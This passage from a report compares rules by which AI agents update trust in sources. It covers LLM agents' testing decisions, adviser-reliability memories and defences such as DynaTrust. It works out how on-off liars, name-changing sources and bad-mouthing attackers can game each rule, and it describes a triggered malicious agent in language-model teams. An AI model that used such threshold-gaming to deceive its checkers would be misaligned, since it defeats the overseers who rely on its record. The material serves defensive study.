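GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a language model can make this kind of decision almost perfectly when it knows the rules. The other models mostly responded to the partner's record, but often in the wrong way. In one test, an agent had to choose a new contract after seeing a partner's work. The best choice was an ordinary contract after a success and one with a performance incentive after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet changed their choice when the evidence changed but bought too much protection both times, choosing the incentive contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure.

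Many models also ran unnecessary tests. In one group of 74 scenarios, an agent could test either of two partners before working with them, and one of the partners might later be replaced. In 32 of them, the best choice was not to test. Sonnet tested in 29 of those 32 and Gemini in 26, while Sol never did.

Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 107 were of the partner who would stay. The models seem to have accounted for the fact that testing someone who may soon leave is less useful, but not for whether the other test was worth its price. In 61 cases, the test couldn't have improved any later decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Haiku did in 8 of 42 scenarios.

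Agents can also learn about a partner by working with it, and several models neglected this. In one scenario, an agent could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but the agent would learn only that at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which improved later choices and lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68.

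The benchmark has 15 scenarios of this kind, where the best choice is to give up a little at first in order to learn. Sol chose correctly in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Sonnet readily gave something up for information when the option was called an audit. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it chose the audit every time that was the best choice, but it never chose to learn from ordinary work. An agent that always hedges by using two sources, and sees only whether the combined result was good, will have a poor record of how reliable each source is.

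The experimenters also tested whether bad estimates of the partner's reliability caused the errors. In 24 scenarios, they gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, correctly updated after every observation. If estimating reliability had been the main problem, this should have removed most of the errors. Of the 396 decisions that could be compared across the seven models, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones.

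Results improved overall, and five of the seven models completed more scenarios without an error. But each model went through each scenario only once, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. Many errors remained even with perfect estimates, which suggests that these models had trouble deciding what to do with a probability. A designer could leave that step to ordinary code, which can compare an expected loss with the price of a check more reliably than most of these models did.

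### Deciding whether to ask anyone

Some designs already estimate a source's reliability, and choose how much to rely on it, outside the model's own reasoning. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory system for a model that can consult six advisers. The system records which past answers turned out to be right and uses them to estimate how likely each adviser, and the model itself, is to be right on the current kind of question. It then reduces the model's attention to the weaker advisers.

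A separate rule decides whether the model should listen to any adviser. Let T be the estimated reliability of the best adviser, κ the model's accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. The expected accuracy with advice is

T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

and the model should consult the advisers only if this is at least κ. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.3. A model that is right 70 percent of the time alone should consult them if T is at least 0.6. A model that is right 85 percent of the time should do so only if T is at least 0.86. A better model therefore needs better advisers.

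Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the advice with plausible but wrong answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder set of questions, where it scored 66.5 percent on its own.

| Share of misleading advice | Accuracy with ordinary consultation | Accuracy with the memory | Questions on which the memory chose to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
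| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Another version ranked the advisers by reliability but always consulted them. It did better than ordinary consultation, but once most of the advice was misleading, it scored lower than the model did without advice. A ranking shows which adviser is most reliable, but not whether that adviser is reliable enough to consult. EigenTrust's shares of trust have the same limitation.

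The memory brought a clear improvement after recording the verified results of only about 170 questions, fewer than 1 percent of the total. But these results came from an answer key, and an agent's own checks would be less accurate. The system also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so it would be slow to adjust if a good adviser suddenly became unreliable.

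## How the rival rules perform on the same histories

A designer who uses ordinary code to update trust still has to choose a rule. Rules are hard to compare in trials because an agent with a stricter rule consults different sources and so collects different evidence. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013), in *Decision making matters*, therefore recommend giving every rule identical input. The figures below come from calculations that apply each rule to the same invented histories, not from an experiment.

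In each history, the agent acts on a claim without checking it if the source's score is at least 0.8, and checks it first if the score is lower. Either way, it then learns whether the claim was true. A threshold of 0.8 suits a claim that would do 5 units of harm if false when a check takes 1 unit, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. The four rules are:

- *Plain counting* uses the Beta score, (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2).
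- *Forgetting* uses the same formula but multiplies old evidence by 0.9 at each step.
- The *asymmetric rule* starts at 0.5, closes a twentieth of the gap to full trust after a right claim, and halves the score after an error.
- The *permanent block* trusts every source until its first error and never uses it again.

### Thirty right claims and an error

After 30 right claims and one error, the scores change as follows:

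- Plain counting goes from 31/32 = 0.97 to 31/33 = 0.94.
- With forgetting, the 30 right claims weigh 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^29 = 9.58, so the score is 10.58 ÷ 11.58 = 0.91. The error shrinks that weight to 8.62 and adds 1 to the errors, which gives 9.62 ÷ 11.62 = 0.83.
- The asymmetric score goes from 1 − 0.5 × 0.95^30 = 0.89 to 0.45. The gap to full trust is now 0.554, and it takes 20 right claims to bring it below 0.2, since 0.554 × 0.95^20 = 0.198.

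If the source is wrong on every claim from claim 31 on, its score under plain counting is still 31/38 = 0.82 after six errors and falls below the threshold only after the seventh, at 31/39 = 0.79. Under forgetting, the score falls to 0.75 after two errors.

| | Plain counting | Forgetting | Asymmetric rule | Permanent block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 30 right claims | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | Trusted |
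| Score after one error | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.45 | Blocked |
| Right claims needed to regain 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Never regains it |
| False claims accepted if the source is wrong from claim 31 on | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lies accepted in the next 100 claims if the source lies whenever the agent trusts it | 26 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, if the source can also change its name | 30 | 21 | 6 | 100 |
| Right claims before the agent trusts a new name | 3 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
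| Claims accepted unchecked after the first error, if an honest source errs on every twentieth claim | All | All | None | None |

The two rows on lying assume that the source can work out its own score. Security researchers usually assume an attacker can do this, and Prost also assumes an adversary who knows the system's rules. Under plain counting, the score is at least 0.8 whenever the number of right claims is at least three more than four times the number of errors. Thirty right claims therefore allow seven lies, one more right claim allows an eighth, and each later lie requires four more. Forgetting requires five right claims per lie in the long run, and the asymmetric rule requires 22. Under all four rules, every claim the agent accepts unchecked from this source after claim 30 is false, because the source tells the truth only when the agent is checking.

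Of the four rules, the permanent block works best against a lying source that keeps its name and worst against one that can change it. An agent using this rule trusts new sources immediately, so the source can lie, take a new name and lie again. Under the asymmetric rule, a source with one error needs 20 correct claims to regain trust but only 18 to earn it under a new name, so it has a small incentive to change its name.

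The honest source in the last row is right 95 percent of the time. Under the asymmetric rule, its score recovers to 0.79 after the first error, just short of the 0.8 threshold, before the next error halves it again. If errors came at random, some gaps between errors would be longer, but reaching 0.8 still takes at least 18 right claims in a row, so the agent would accept at most 40 percent of this source's claims unchecked.

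None of the rules can distinguish an honest slip from a planted contradiction. The number of false claims an agent accepts under each rule before it stops trusting a source that has gone bad (7, 2, 1 and 1) is also the number of planted contradictions that would end its trust in a good one. If a rule uses only a list of right and wrong verdicts, making it react faster to a real failure also makes it easier, to the same degree, to discredit an honest source.

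These results depend on the threshold. At 0.7, plain counting, forgetting and the asymmetric rule would accept 13, 3 and 1 false claims from the source that goes bad. At 0.9, they would accept 3, 1 and 0. The asymmetric rule would accept none because its score is still below 0.9 after 30 right claims. Jelenc and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran five trust models with two ways of choosing a partner. One method always chose the most trusted partner, and the other chose at random, with better odds for more trusted partners. With medium settings, the models' rankings under the two methods had a slightly negative correlation (−0.2). Beta counting ordered the partners much more accurately when the agent sometimes tried less trusted ones.

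### What published simulations found

Researchers have built shared test environments for trust rules since the mid-2000s. The best known is ART (Agent Reputation and Trust), in which agents compete to appraise paintings. Three international competitions had used it by the time Carbo and Molina-Lopez wrote *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*. But every transaction in ART has the same price, so a seller can't earn trust on cheap items and then cheat on expensive ones.

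Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, built their own market for this reason. It had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random, and a third followed a planned attack. Buyers found out 14 days after a purchase whether the seller had cheated, and always reported it truthfully. The table gives a cheat's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, for two of the five systems tested. Under the "trust units" system, a seller must pledge units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale, and loses them if it cheats.

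| Seller's behaviour | Beta counting | Trust units |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random | 63% | 0% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then changes its name | 59% | 101% |
| Always cheats and keeps changing its name | 229% | 292% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 126% | 35% |
| Runs all three planned attacks from separate accounts | 288% | 578% |

All five systems lost to the seller that kept changing its name, and cheaters didn't need to know which system they faced. Kerr and Cohen hadn't tuned the attacks' settings, so a serious attacker might do better. Each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen say the results varied little between runs.

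Studies of the on-off attack also match the arithmetic. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, derive the same four right claims per lie for Beta counting at a threshold of 0.8. An attacker can calculate this from the threshold alone, but against an asymmetric rule it also needs the rule's settings. For one asymmetric rule, they found that it took seven right claims to make up for each lie. When the penalty grows with each lie, their formula gives 13 right claims after the first lie, 26 after the second, 54 after the third and 122 after the fourth. An honest source that made four mistakes would need just as many.

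In *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, an existing trust model kept the trust score of an attacker that misbehaved 20 percent of the time above 0.8, and that of one that misbehaved half the time above 0.5, roughly as an ordinary average would. A rule that lowers trust in much larger steps than it raises it brought the second attacker's score below 0.1 within ten interactions. This report's asymmetric rule would also bring such a source down to about 0.09 on average.

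*Trust Attacks and Defense in the Social Internet of Things* (2025) simulated seven attacks on a network of 100 devices that all used the same trust rule. Bad-mouthing was among the fastest and most destructive attacks. On-off attacks and whitewashing took longer to have an effect but did about as much harm. The network was very simple and the simulation tested only one rule, so it can't show which rule works best.

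Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, compared four models for dealing with dishonest raters, who praised a dishonest seller and criticized its honest rival. Zhang's measure runs from 1, when honest buyers always choose the honest seller, to −1, when they always choose the dishonest one. A version of Beta counting that discards ratings far from the majority scored 0.84 against raters who lied constantly, −0.48 when they kept changing their names, and −0.98 when they outnumbered honest raters 14 to 6. Two other models scored above 0.9 against the first two attacks but −1.00 against a dishonest majority whose members also kept changing their names. No model withstood all six attacks in the study.

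Strict rules also caused harm. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for teams of code-writing language models in which one agent behaves well until a trigger turns it malicious.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
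| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust combines an asymmetric Beta score with a vote by other agents on suspicious instructions. It let through 2.4 percentage points more of the attacks than instant isolation did, but completed 18.4 points more of the ordinary work.

Too much distrust can make an agent less safe. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) simulated devices that report whether a radio band is in use. Ignoring distrusted devices helped a lot under heavy on-off attacks. But when attackers lied 40 percent of the time, ignoring distrusted devices left too few reports and led to slightly more mistakes than using every report.

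### Adding safeguards to plain counting

Plain counting is the fairest of the four rules to honest sources and among the easiest to exploit, which makes it a good base for testing safeguards one at a time. The table covers the 100 claims after the first 30. It assumes that a false claim can do up to 100 units of harm, and that the source chooses which claims to lie about and changes its name whenever this lets it tell more lies.

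| Safeguard | Lies accepted | Greatest possible loss | Extra checks on an honest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3,000 | None |
| Cap: check every claim worth more than 10 units | 30 | 300 | Every claim above the cap |
| Probation: check the next ten claims after any error | 25 | 2,500 | Half of all claims, if it errs on every twentieth |
| Entry requirement: check a newcomer's first 20 claims | 26 | 2,600 | 17 of its first 20 claims |
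| All three | 10 | 100 | All of the above |

**A cap on stakes** limits the damage from each lie but not the number of lies. Of the rival rules, it works best against a source that is honest about trivial matters and lies about important ones. In Kerr and Cohen's market, linking trust to the value of a sale cut the profit from that strategy to 35 percent of an honest seller's. It did not stop sellers from changing their names, because every new seller started with some trust units. A cap also does not protect against bad-mouthing, since a planted contradiction lowers an honest source's score just as far.

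**Probation** makes the agent respond to the first error, even when the score has barely moved. A source that is wrong from claim 31 on gets one false claim past the agent instead of seven. An on-off attacker that keeps its name gets ten lies past the agent in 100 claims instead of 26. If it can take a new name, which needs only three right claims, it gets 25 past.

**Diagnosing the source's type** is the only one of these safeguards that can distinguish a slip from a lie. In the earlier example of careful, careless and deceptive sources, suppose the 30 right claims were all ordinary. If the error is also on an ordinary claim, trust stays at 0.98 on ordinary claims and 0.96 on profitable ones. If the error is on a profitable claim, trust is 0.97 on ordinary claims but 0.73 on profitable ones, so the agent starts checking only the claims the source has a reason to lie about.

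Fourteen correct ordinary claims then bring trust on profitable claims back to 0.8. After a second lie, it takes 123. This is an excellent defence against a source that can't tell when the agent is checking, but a source that knows its score can tell the truth about profitable matters until the checks stop. The agent takes each of these truths as strong evidence of honesty, because it expects a deceptive source to lie about nine profitable claims in ten. On average, fewer than two such truths then make up for each lie, which is worse than plain counting, where it takes four.

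The agent should therefore judge a source's motives using checks that the source can't predict. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a suitable design for networks of language models. The operator sets each agent's influence based on its answers to ten warm-up questions, then keeps adjusting it based on a randomly chosen fifth of later questions. A malicious agent that behaves well throughout the warm-up still can't tell which of its later answers will count.

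Diagnosis may also make bad-mouthing worse, because an attacker can plant a contradiction of a profitable claim and make an honest source look deceptive. None of the safeguards prevents this, but splitting the blame between the two sources limits the damage. If an unknown page with a trust score of 0.6 contradicts a source that the asymmetric rule scores at 0.89, the probability that the source is wrong is about 15 percent. If the agent weights the two possible updates by that probability, the source's score falls to 0.83 instead of 0.45 and stays above the threshold.

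**An entry requirement** helps strict rules most. If the agent also checks a newcomer's first 20 claims, it accepts 5 lies in 100 claims under the permanent block, down from 100. Under plain counting, the number falls only from 30 to 26, because the liar seldom needed a new name. Under the asymmetric rule, starting newcomers at 0.4 instead of 0.5 is enough to make a source with one error prefer reform, because starting over under a new name then takes 22 correct claims and recovering takes only 20. As a result, every honest newcomer goes through four more checks.

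Counting claims is a weak barrier to entry against software that can answer twenty easy questions in seconds. A deposit that the source forfeits when it lies is harder to get around, but it has to exceed what the source could gain from the lie. A cap on stakes makes this feasible. If no unchecked lie can earn more than 10 units, a deposit slightly above 10 is enough. Without the cap, the deposit would have to exceed the gain from the most valuable lie the source might ever tell.

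Reid and colleagues propose binding every agent to a verified person or organisation instead. A new name would then inherit its owner's record, and honest newcomers would face no extra penalty. Getting everyone to join would be hard, because an agent can require this of the agents it hires but can't realistically require it of every website it reads.

A newcomer doesn't always need to earn trust. When DynaTrust isolates a compromised agent, it starts a clean copy in the same role, and in a sample run the copy's trust score reached about 0.95 almost immediately. This is reasonable because the operator created the copy, so the attacker can't use it to escape a bad record.

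### When safeguards work together

Together, the three safeguards in the table reduce the greatest possible loss from 3,000 units to 100. None of them alone brings it below 300. The cap reduces the harm from each lie, probation makes lies less frequent, and the entry requirement stops the source from avoiding probation by changing its name.

Safeguards can also make one another less necessary. Suppose sources can't change their names and, without a cap, each lie does 100 units of harm. Over 100 claims from an on-off attacker, an agent using plain counting loses 2,674 units, from 26 lies and 74 checks. Probation reduces this to 1,090, from 10 lies and 90 checks. With an honest source, probation adds about 50 checks, so it is worthwhile if more than about 3 percent of sources are attackers. With a cap that limits the harm from each lie to 10 units, the agent loses 334 units to the attacker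 under plain counting and 190 under probation. Probation is then worthwhile only if more than about a quarter of sources are attackers. An agent that can enforce a cap should therefore do that first, and save probation for sources it has some reason to suspect.

DynaTrust combines defences, and Li and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on 20 pairings of software and model.

| Parts in use | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
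|---|---|---|
| A small model that screens each instruction | Under 10% in every case | Under 4% in every case |
| Voting by other agents | 41% on average | 15% on average |
| Everything except the trust history | 80% on average | 7% on average |
| Everything | 92% on average | 2% on average |

The trust history stopped more attacks and reduced false alarms, and a stricter threshold couldn't have done both. But most of the protection came from examining each instruction. In a sample run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the malicious agent's score dropped at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time, and the system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69. The voting also relies on most of the chosen voters being honest.

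The order in which safeguards are applied can matter as much as the choice of safeguards. Zhang combined Beta counting's majority filter with a model that weights raters by how well they agree with the buyer's own experience. When the filter came first and attackers were in the majority, it discarded the honest ratings, and the combination scored −0.96. When the buyer removed raters with poor records before applying the filter, the combination scored 0.96, and at least 0.87 against every attack in the study. An agent that pools reports should likewise compare each reporter's claims with its own checks before it filters by majority.
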